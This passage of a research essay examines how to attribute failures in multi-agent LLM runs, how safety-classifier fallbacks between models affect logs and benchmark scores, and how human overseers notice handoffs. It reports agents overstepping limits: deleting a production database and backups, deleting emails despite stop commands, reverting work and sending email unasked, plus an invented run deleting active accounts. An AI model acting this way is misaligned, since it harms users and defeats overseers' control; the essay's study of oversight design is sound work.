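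A failure type doesn't identify where the error began. Wang, Wen and colleagues assigned the MAST type "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a made-up fact in 16, a faulty transfer between agents in 6, a misread result in 4 and a defective task description in 2. The verifier would have needed to check something different for each of these kinds of error.

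*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for testing whether software can find the source of a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, which is the earliest step where a correction would have turned the failure into a success.

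A much larger successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, according to *ReCast* (2026). Three hand-labelled datasets listed in *CatchBench* (2026) contain 148 to 200 runs each. The creators of Who&When Pro took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only those that then failed. They therefore know the cause of each failure without having to judge it afterwards, although inserted errors may differ from those that agents make on their own.

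In these datasets an "agent" is usually a role, such as planner or web surfer. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that GPT-4o generated all 184 runs in Who&When, so attributing an error to the web surfer means attributing it to GPT-4o acting on the web surfer's instructions. Cemri and colleagues used different models in different set-ups, but only one model within each. Researchers can use both datasets to trace how an error moves through a record, but not to test whether a second model is better or worse than the first at noticing it.

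The chains that Jamshidi and colleagues tested and the handoff experiments with coding agents both mix models, but those studies measured the quality of answers or the share of tasks solved and didn't label the step that caused each failure. Who&When Pro labels the agent, the step and the type of error, but not the model. Researchers could answer the question directly with a set of failed runs that change models partway through and have the decisive step labelled, but nobody seems to have published one.

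### How often software finds the responsible step

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains two measures that researchers use to score attribution tools. Step accuracy is the share of failures for which the tool picks the right step. Agent accuracy is the share for which it picks any step taken by the responsible agent. An agent usually takes many steps, so high agent accuracy is easier to achieve.

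On Who&When, the best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent responsible for an error and 14.2 percent for identifying the step. Step accuracy may be low partly because the benchmark contains only the agents' outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that outputs alone are not enough for a reliable attribution in at least 21 percent of the benchmark's cases.

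Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, consists of 220 failed runs and includes everything each agent read. In the main tests, GPT-4o could look up individual steps in the record before it named a culprit:

| What the tool received | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record, without the correct answer to the task | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Full record and the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
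| Full record, the correct answer and a way to replay steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The outputs-only test also included the correct answer, so the improvement from 17 to 30.3 percent comes from the additional records. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

Early errors were the hardest to find in one of the three systems, Magentic-One, where a coordinating agent directs several specialists. Step accuracy was 8 percent for errors in the first third of a run, 19 percent in the second third and 52 percent in the last. If runs with handoffs show the same pattern, tools will most often miss the sending model's mistakes, because that model acts earlier in the run.

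Finding the model responsible for an error is in one respect easier than finding the exact step. If the error is at step 4 and a tool picks step 6, the result still leads to the right model as long as the handoff came after step 6. But a tool that correctly identifies the responsible agent may be no help, because after a fallback the same agent has run on two models.

Experts don't always agree on which agent or step caused a failure either. Before the three annotators of TraceElephant discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations, so it collects several expert opinions on each case.

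Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of responsibility. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues do the same unless a later component was supposed to check for such errors. In that case they blame the failed check, because the run could still have recovered at that point. An investigator who names a model should therefore say which rule they applied.

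Accuracy also depends on the judge. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested automated judges that, among other things, classify a failure as the agent's fault or the result of a faulty task. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with code execution, came close to human agreement (0.833 on a similar scale). Weaker judges too often attributed failures to the task and generated false but plausible defences of the agent.

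### When a content filter produces the failure

Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 Who&When runs of Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter blocked a call from the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the experiment software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator, mostly the web surfer, in 21 of the 25.

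This result comes from a text search of the raw records, so it doesn't depend on Claude's annotations. The labels may still be right, because the web surfer may already have made a serious mistake before the filter was triggered. But the dataset had no label for a failure caused by the filter or the surrounding software, so researchers who test attribution tools on these runs are partly testing them on answers that neither a model nor an agent produced.

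A safety fallback could be harder to spot in such a dataset. The filter in those runs returned an error code, and the invented answer came directly after it. After a fallback, the agent continues with ordinary-looking steps, so even a careful annotator may have no reason to suspect an interruption.

### What an orchestrator has to record

To attribute an error to a model, an investigator needs information about each call, and the orchestrator has to save most of it while the run is going on:

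| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Requested and acting model for each call | Which model wrote this step? |
| Reason for any change of model | Was it a classifier, a failover rule or the user? |
| Input of each call | What could the model have known at that point? |
| Parent call | Which step started this subagent or retry? |
| Acting model in each subagent | Which model wrote the summary that the main agent used? |
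| Tool effects | What changed outside the trajectory, and can anyone undo it? |

Tool effects need a separate record, because restoring an agent to an earlier step doesn't reverse the changes it made elsewhere. In the run with Alex Turner, the account would have kept its new name even if the agent had been restored. There is little research on such cases so far. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the agents changed nothing in a shared or outside system.

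TraceElephant's format covers much of this list. The fields it lists for each step include the input and output, the tool calls with their results, and the agent's name, but not the model that acted. The format also assigns identifiers by agent name, so two models that ran the same agent would share one identifier.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, comes closer to capturing what is needed to trace a handoff. By 2025, its draft conventions for generative AI had one field for the model a program requested and another for the model named in the response. Each entry can also identify the parent call that started it. But a single response field can't describe an answer that two models wrote, as when a classifier stops one model mid-sentence and another finishes. The orchestrator would have to store the fallback block as well.

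Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, records both models for every fallback answer and keeps the API's list of attempts. It adds the same kind of entry for turns written under sticky routing, so searching for these entries finds every turn the fallback model wrote. Inspect's viewer marks the calls with a badge, and a short script can list them across many logs.

Inspect also counts the fallbacks in each sample (one attempt at one task) and groups them by requested and acting model. The count includes fallbacks from subagents and from any model that grades the result. If the agent and the grader both request Fable 5, the count doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 did some of the work or some of the grading. The researcher has to check the individual calls to find out.

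The saved response may not show why the model changed. According to Inspect's documentation, the API doesn't report the refusal category when a fallback model answers, but Anthropic's documentation shows the category in the fallback block. The two pages may describe different versions of the API, so a developer who needs the reason should check that the saved response includes it.

Outsiders usually have far less information. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 publicly documented incidents and found that the reports rarely give consistent details of an agent's set-up, such as whether it needed approval for its actions. Readers of these reports are unlikely to learn which model was acting at the time.

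### Why refusals and fallback answers need separate counts

A refusal from Claude doesn't appear as an error. Even in a batch, where a developer submits many requests together and collects the results later, a refused request has the result type `succeeded`.

Anthropic advises comparing the number of refusals with the number of fallback answers, on the assumption that every refusal should lead to a fallback answer. If there are 12 refusals and 11 fallback answers, one request got no answer. That request may have come from a subagent or a background job whose developer forgot the fallback setting.

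Sticky routing complicates this comparison because it adds fallback answers without adding refusals. Suppose a model refuses 4 requests in a run, the fallback model answers 3 of them, and 40 sticky turns follow. The log then contains 4 refusals and 43 fallback answers, and these totals don't show that one request went unanswered. If the developer counts sticky turns separately, they can compare the 4 refusals with 3 fallback answers and see that one is missing.

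The developer still needs the count of 43 fallback answers, because it shows how much of the run the fallback model wrote. The number of refusals doesn't reliably show this, since one refusal can lead to one fallback answer or a hundred.

### How a fallback changes a benchmark score

By default, Inspect treats a refusal as ordinary output, so the task typically scores zero, just as it would if the model had attempted the task and failed. Turning on `fail_on_refusal` makes the refusal an error, which alerts the researcher. With a fallback, the task gets a normal score, but another model may have produced the scored output.

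The effect on the total is simple to calculate:

```
score = (1 − f) × r + f × b
```

Here f is the share of tasks that a classifier flags, r is the success rate on the other tasks, and b is the success rate on the flagged ones. Without a fallback, b is zero.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and the classifier flags 20. The requested model solves 144 of the other 180, and the runs with a fallback solve 12 of the 20 flagged tasks. These invented figures give three different scores:

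- 72 percent without fallback, because the 20 refusals count as failures.
- 78 percent with fallback.
- 80 percent on the tasks without a flag, where the requested model did all the work.

A customer deciding whether to use the service with fallback would want the 78 percent score. None of the three scores measures the requested model's ability on the whole benchmark, because nobody knows how it would have done on the flagged tasks. The 78 percent score is the easiest to mistake for that measure, because the researcher sees no cluster of zeros that would suggest refusals. Fallback can change a score by much more than this, as it did for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, where the difference was almost 38 points.

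Running the test in batch mode can also change the score, because Inspect ignores the fallback setting in that mode, though it gives a warning. In the invented benchmark, a researcher who missed the warning could get 78 percent from a normal run and 72 percent from a batch, then conclude that the model had become worse.

In an agent benchmark, the flagged tasks don't measure the fallback model on its own, because the requested model may have done the first half of the work. Reporting the share of tasks with a fallback, and the success rates with and without one, would be more informative. The two success rates still wouldn't be a fair comparison of the models, because the classifier selects tasks by subject and the flagged ones may be harder.

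### One wrong assumption in a run with two models

In this invented run, an online shop asks an agent to delete customer accounts that nobody has used since July 1, 2025. The orchestrator requests Fable 5.1 with a fallback setting. It saves the messages, tool results and summaries of the model's reasoning, but its log has only one model name, at the top of the session.

| Step | What happens | Acting model | Model in the log |
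|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The agent reads the first rows of the customer file and states that the dates put the month first | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 |
| 7 | The agent opens the support notes, which include attack code that a customer reported | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 |
| 8 | A classifier blocks the next call. The fallback model selects the accounts with a script, which warns that it skipped rows with a month above 12 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
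| 9 | A subagent compares the selection with the customer file and reports that it is correct | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 |
| 10 | The agent deletes the accounts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |

Two days later, active customers complain that they can't log in. The dates in the file are written with the day first, so 05/09/2025 means September 5. The agent had read it as May 9, which was before the cutoff.

Fable 5.1 made the error at step 4. In the rows it had read, both numbers were 12 or lower, so either order was possible. Opus 4.8 acted on the error twice, when it selected the accounts and when it deleted them.

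Opus 4.8 could also have caught the error, because the script's warning about impossible months contradicted the assumption. The subagent had a better chance, since checking the selection was its whole task and it had the original file. The shop's programmer could have caught it only if the orchestrator had asked for approval before the deletion and shown some of the original dates.

Zhang and colleagues' rule places the decisive error at step 4, because the correct date order would have prevented the deletion, while Chen and colleagues' rule places it at step 9, where the subagent failed to do its job. Fable 5.1 was acting at both steps, so the log happens to show the right model under either rule.

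The log is still misleading about the cause. The saved summary of Fable 5.1's reasoning at step 4 includes a warning that the date order is a guess and that the agent should check it before deleting anything. The API dropped that reasoning when Opus 4.8 took over, so Opus 4.8 had only the visible message, which presented the guess as a fact. An investigator who believes that Fable 5.1 also wrote steps 8 and 10 would wrongly conclude that the model ignored its own warning.

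The developer might also try to reproduce the failure by replaying the step, as Chen and colleagues did. Knowing only the session's model name, the developer would send step 8 to Fable 5.1, and the classifier would probably block it again. If the developer removed the support notes to avoid the block, Fable 5.1 would still have its earlier reasoning and might check the date order, so the failure might not happen again.

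The two explanations also call for different fixes. If Fable 5.1 had ignored its own doubt, the developer might add an instruction to review earlier notes before any deletion. That instruction wouldn't have helped Opus 4.8, which never received the note. An instruction to state unconfirmed assumptions in visible messages would have let Opus 4.8 see the doubt.

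## What human overseers notice and which designs help them

The shop's programmer had no chance to react to the handoff, because the log showed only one model name, at the top. Even a notice at step 8 might not have been enough. The programmer would have had to be at the screen, see the notice, realise that Opus 4.8 lacked Fable 5.1's doubts about the dates, and intervene before step 10.

Nobody seems to have tested how many supervisors notice when the model changes during an agent run. The evidence comes instead from one large case of model switching in a chat service, experiments with swapped answers and false model names, and studies of people who lost control of an agent for other reasons.

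### ChatGPT's rerouting in September 2025

*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, September 2, 2025) said that OpenAI would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI added that this could happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". Readers of the announcement therefore knew that switches could happen, but they couldn't tell whether a particular answer came after one.

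Later that month, users of GPT-4o, an older model with a loyal following, reacted strongly to changes in its answers. On September 27, Nick Turley confirmed the routing in the statement Willison reproduced and added that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." The news site The Decoder reported that users could tell a switch had happened only by asking, and that they had identified a variant called `gpt-5-chat-safety`. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* called the model picker "basically UI theater". *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about model releases, includes a similar complaint that the service kept overriding a user's choice of model.

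Answering on request is weak disclosure because users need a reason to ask. The routing also applied to single messages. "Which model are you?" has no emotional content, so the model the user had selected may have answered it, even if another model wrote the previous reply. A model may also give the wrong name. A DeepSeek model that Tian tested called itself ChatGPT in 64 percent of new conversations. OpenAI can prevent this mistake by putting the right name in each model's instructions, but the model that answers might still not be the one that wrote the previous reply.

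Some users sensed that something had changed. Wu collected 61,846 posts that 6,270 accounts made with the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to sort them. Of the 27,560 posts with a specific demand, 20.9 percent opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that includes routing, changed settings and safety restrictions, and 46.3 percent demanded that OpenAI explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. Wu has not yet checked the sorting of demands against human coders. The larger limitation is that people used this hashtag because they wanted to keep GPT-4o, so the posts can't show how many people received a rerouted answer and noticed nothing.

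People may also notice a change but misidentify it. Many #keep4o users felt that newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models by scoring 2,100 responses across 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. Empathy scores did not change, but the models differed in how cautious they were, such as how early they detected a crisis and how readily they gave advice. The scores may not capture everything that users meant by empathy. Still, an overseer who senses a difference after a handoff could easily look for the problem in the wrong place.

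### Experiments with swapped answers and false names

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested whether people notice when someone swaps the answer they chose. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers. In four trials per participant, the researchers presented the rejected answer as the chosen one and asked the participant to justify it. Thirty-nine participants missed all four swaps. Nine people described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not objected to any of the swaps when they happened.

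These participants had just chosen between the two answers, which should make a swap easier to notice than a change of author in a long log. But they had little reason to care about the answers. A programmer reading changes to their own code would probably pay closer attention.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, varied the model's name instead. They told each of 162 participants the name of the GPT or Claude model they would be using. The name was false for 108 participants, half of whom had a weaker model than the one named and half a stronger one. The mismatch lasted for the whole session, so the experiment resembles a run in which the display still shows the requested model long after a fallback.

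Before using their model, participants who expected a better one than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a worse one. Everyone then used their model to make an image, write a job-related message and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the ratings had moved towards the models' real abilities, but a gap remained, so using a model only partly corrected the impression its false name had given.

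People who expected a better model also handed in acronyms closer to the model's own wording. On a scale where 1 means identical text, their average similarity was 0.32, compared with 0.17 for people who expected a worse model. The false name may not explain all of this difference, because the people who expected a better model were also using weaker models on average. If it explains some of it, a programmer who sees an outdated model name might accept more edits unchanged.

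### When people notice that an agent has gone wrong

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), Ting Yan studied public bug reports about the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Yan screened 106 of 1,161 reports and reconstructed 30 incidents in which the agent or one of its controls did something the user had not expected. The study concerns loss of control in general, not model changes.

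No user in the 30 incidents reported noticing a problem before the action began. Nine noticed during the action, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only after it had done damage. The absence of earlier detections is partly due to the method, because people who see a problem coming and prevent it have little to report. The other counts are more informative, although one researcher coded all the cases and chose them for their detail.

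In 17 incidents, the control worked as designed, but the user couldn't see what it covered. One of these comes close to a hidden handoff, because the rules changed even though the user's task and requests stayed the same. A "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off the user's project permissions and automatic checks for three days, while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem.

Noticing the problem often wasn't enough to solve it. The user's response fully contained the problem in six incidents, partly contained it in eight, and failed in another eight. In the rest, the user did not try to contain it or the outcome is unknown. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to reverse the changes without checking for unsaved work.

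Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents, which also concern loss of control in general, into 12 types of failure. A person took part in each of the system's contributions in 453 incidents, and the system worked more independently in the other 242. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it in time. This happened in 54 of the more independent cases (22 percent) and 6 of the others (about 1 percent).

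The researchers draw no conclusions from such differences because their data depend on which incidents became public. But the pattern makes sense, since an agent working alone can finish a harmful action before anyone reacts. In one incident, a Cursor agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

### Why long unattended runs are the hard case

A clear notice doesn't help if it appears while the supervisor is asleep or in a meeting. Suppose a programmer glances at the screen every 30 minutes, and the agent deletes the accounts three minutes after the handoff. If the handoff is equally likely at any moment, the programmer has a 10 percent chance (3 divided by 30) of looking in time, however the notice is worded or coloured.

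A message to the programmer's phone could help, but only if the programmer can also stop the run from there. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an alignment director at Meta who saw OpenClaw, an open-source agent, begin deleting her email. Her repeated stop commands had no effect, and she had to get to her computer to end the process. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

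Even a supervisor who stays at the screen is likely to become less attentive. In a run of 300 steps with one handoff, almost every check of the model's name confirms what the supervisor already knew. Yan cites earlier research showing that long periods of reliable operation make people worse at monitoring. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a fatal case in which a Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months without serious trouble. On the final trip, Autopilot was active for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

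*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* recommends giving people both the time and the ability to monitor automation and step in. Nobody has that time during an overnight run, so the orchestrator has to save the handoff information until the programmer returns and hold back any action that needs review before it happens. A list of the steps each model took, shown before the closing message, would help the programmer more than a notice that scrolled past overnight.

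### Five designs for the same handoff

Suppose the shop's programmer starts the deletion job in the evening and returns the next morning. As before, the classifier blocks Fable 5.1 at step 8, and the agent deletes the accounts at step 10.

| Design | Benefit | Cost | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every response | In the morning, the programmer can see which model took each step | Nearly every label repeats the one before it | The accounts are gone before anyone reads the labels |
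| Announce only the change | One message at step 8 stands out | The programmer has to remember it or scroll back to it | Someone who starts watching at step 9 may think Fable 5.1 is still acting |
| Pause until a person decides | The agent deletes nothing overnight, and the programmer can choose the model | The job waits until morning, even after a false positive | The programmer may choose to continue without learning that the date order was a guess |
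| Continue on the fallback model | The job is done by morning | A weaker model makes decisions without its predecessor's reasoning | Active customers lose their accounts |
| Stop the run | The agent deletes nothing, and one model did all the work | The programmer has to start again, and the same file may trigger another block | The programmer may repeat a step that had already taken effect |

A service can combine labels and notices that inform the programmer with any choice about whether the agent pauses, continues or stops. The Claude apps, for example, continue and show both a notice and a label. This would give the shop's programmer a good explanation in the morning, but it would not save the accounts.

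The joint-activity heuristics include a scale of how forcefully a system intervenes in someone's work. The scale runs from showing nothing, through displaying and highlighting information, to interrupting the user, stopping the work and taking control. A label displays information, a notice highlights it, and a pause interrupts the user, who must respond before the work continues.

With silent fallback, the service makes a decision about the user's task without asking or telling them. This may be why such a convenient design made some people so angry. A visible fallback makes the same decision but lets the user reverse it.

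The heuristics are expert advice, not proof that a design works. They draw on 120 articles and were revised after feedback from two groups of practitioners, one of eight people and one of 13. The paper says that researchers still need to test them in practice.

### Turning automatic switching off

Users of the Claude apps can already choose whether a flagged request switches models or pauses. If they turn off "Switch models when a message is flagged", the request waits until they edit it or pick a weaker model.

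Editing the message makes sense in a chat, where the user probably typed the flagged words. In the shop's run, the flagged text is in the support notes, so rewriting the original request wouldn't help. To stay on Fable 5.1, the programmer would probably have to go back to before step 7 and tell the agent to leave the notes alone.

Yan describes a pause that gave the user no useful way forward. A Codex user reviewed a safety block and pressed "Continue", but the logs record 15 identical terminations. The last eight attempts each ended within four to eight seconds, before the agent had used any tool. A pause should therefore show the user what triggered the block and which available choices would avoid another one.

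The Claude setting is also too coarse for many agent runs. It applies to every subject that can trigger a fallback, whatever the agent is about to do. A programmer may be willing to let Opus 4.8 read files and run tests overnight but not delete anything. Leaving switching on means the handoff itself won't pause the run before a deletion, but turning it off may leave the agent waiting all night because of a harmless file. There seem to be no public figures on how many people change the setting or what they choose when a conversation pauses.

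### Asking before the action instead of at the handoff

Many people seem to want a say over particular actions more than over the whole run. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and, after each one, rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. Ratings averaged 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for each of the other four tasks.

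The lowest rating was for checking which version of an assignment to submit, which the researchers had designed as the highest-stakes task. The agent only identified the file, so the students could still check its choice before submitting it. All 20 students were concerned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student said they had told the agent to send the email but still expected it to wait for a review.

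The study had few participants, all from one university, and the model did not change during the tasks. Unlike the other tasks, the email was hard to take back and another person would read it. The results can't show which difference mattered more, but they suggest that users most welcome a request for approval just before an action they can't undo.

For the shop, this means asking for approval at step 10 instead of step 8. Opus 4.8 could select the accounts overnight and the subagent could check them, but the orchestrator would hold the deletion until morning. The request would include a few of the original dates, the script's warning about skipped rows, and the fact that the model had changed at step 8. A programmer who saw the date 13/09/2025 would realise that the day came first. They could catch the mistake without knowing which model had made it or having seen any notice of the handoff.

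This design also leaves errors, because it can be difficult for the orchestrator to recognise which actions are irreversible. The Cursor agent that deleted the database used an access token issued for managing web domains, and nobody had realised that the token could also delete production data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also warn that people can start approving requests without checking them. If an orchestrator asked before every file edit, the programmer would probably get used to approving and would approve the deletion just as quickly.

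### Will people ignore frequent notices?

Notices about the model may also go unread, because people tend to stop reading messages they see often and never need to act on. Pochampally and colleagues expect users to ignore activity logs that are too detailed, and according to the joint-activity heuristics, too many signals can hide the important ones. These predictions are reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured how often people overlook or dismiss a notice that the model has changed.

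An interface should notify people only when the acting model differs from the one in the previous step, including when the requested model returns. Suppose a 300-step run falls back at step 100 and the API then retries the requested model every 20 steps. If the classifier blocks every retry before any output, each retry adds a new fallback block to the response. An interface that showed a notice for every fallback block would show 11, although the acting model changed only once.

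The notice of a handoff is accurate even when the classifier flags a harmless file by mistake, because a different model is still doing the work. This makes it more reliable than an alarm that warns of a danger and is often wrong. But the notice can be irrelevant if both models would do the remaining work equally well.

Some users would also see far more notices than others. Adiniaev and colleagues asked Fable 5 health questions, and a pause at every fallback would have required 243 decisions. Few people would have considered the last of those carefully. A label is better than a pause for such users because they can ignore it when they don't need it.

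It therefore seems sensible to match the strength of the signal to what the user has to do. The interface can always show the acting model, highlight each change, and interrupt only before an action that someone should review. The heuristics also recommend giving an important signal a unique look or sound. In a coding agent's window, a model change printed in the same style as hundreds of test results would be easy to miss.

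### Do users need model names or good results?

A user might object that only the quality of the work matters, not the name of the model. The experiment with false names gives this some support. Morabito and colleagues found that the real model's ability predicted the quality of what people produced (standardised coefficient 0.44), whereas the name people saw had no clear effect (0.14, p = 0.28). GPT-5 scored the work, and its agreement with human raters was modest, as was the raters' agreement with each other.

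Model names can also mislead overseers. Participants who expected a weaker model thought less of it before using it. A programmer who sees that Opus 4.8 has taken over might distrust good work, or spend an hour checking edits that the tests already cover.

But the participants in that experiment were making something with the model. Morabito and colleagues point out that trust has a more direct effect when people decide whether to accept a system's advice, because that decision determines whether the final answer is right. Supervising an agent is often more like taking advice. The shop's programmer has to decide whether to let the agent's deletion script run.

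The programmer can't judge the result in time, because customers don't complain until two days later. If good tests would catch any mistake before it mattered, the programmer could reasonably ignore the model's name. Without such tests, a change of model is one of the few signs that the next steps need a closer look.

The objection is right that a name alone is of limited use. Users can't tell from it, for example, that the new model lacks the reasoning from earlier steps. At step 8, the shop's programmer would have learned more from a notice that also explained the new mode, as the joint-activity heuristics advise: "Opus 4.8 has taken over from Fable 5.1 and will probably continue for the rest of this run. It can't see Fable 5.1's reasoning from steps 1 to 7, so check any assumptions from those steps before approving a deletion."
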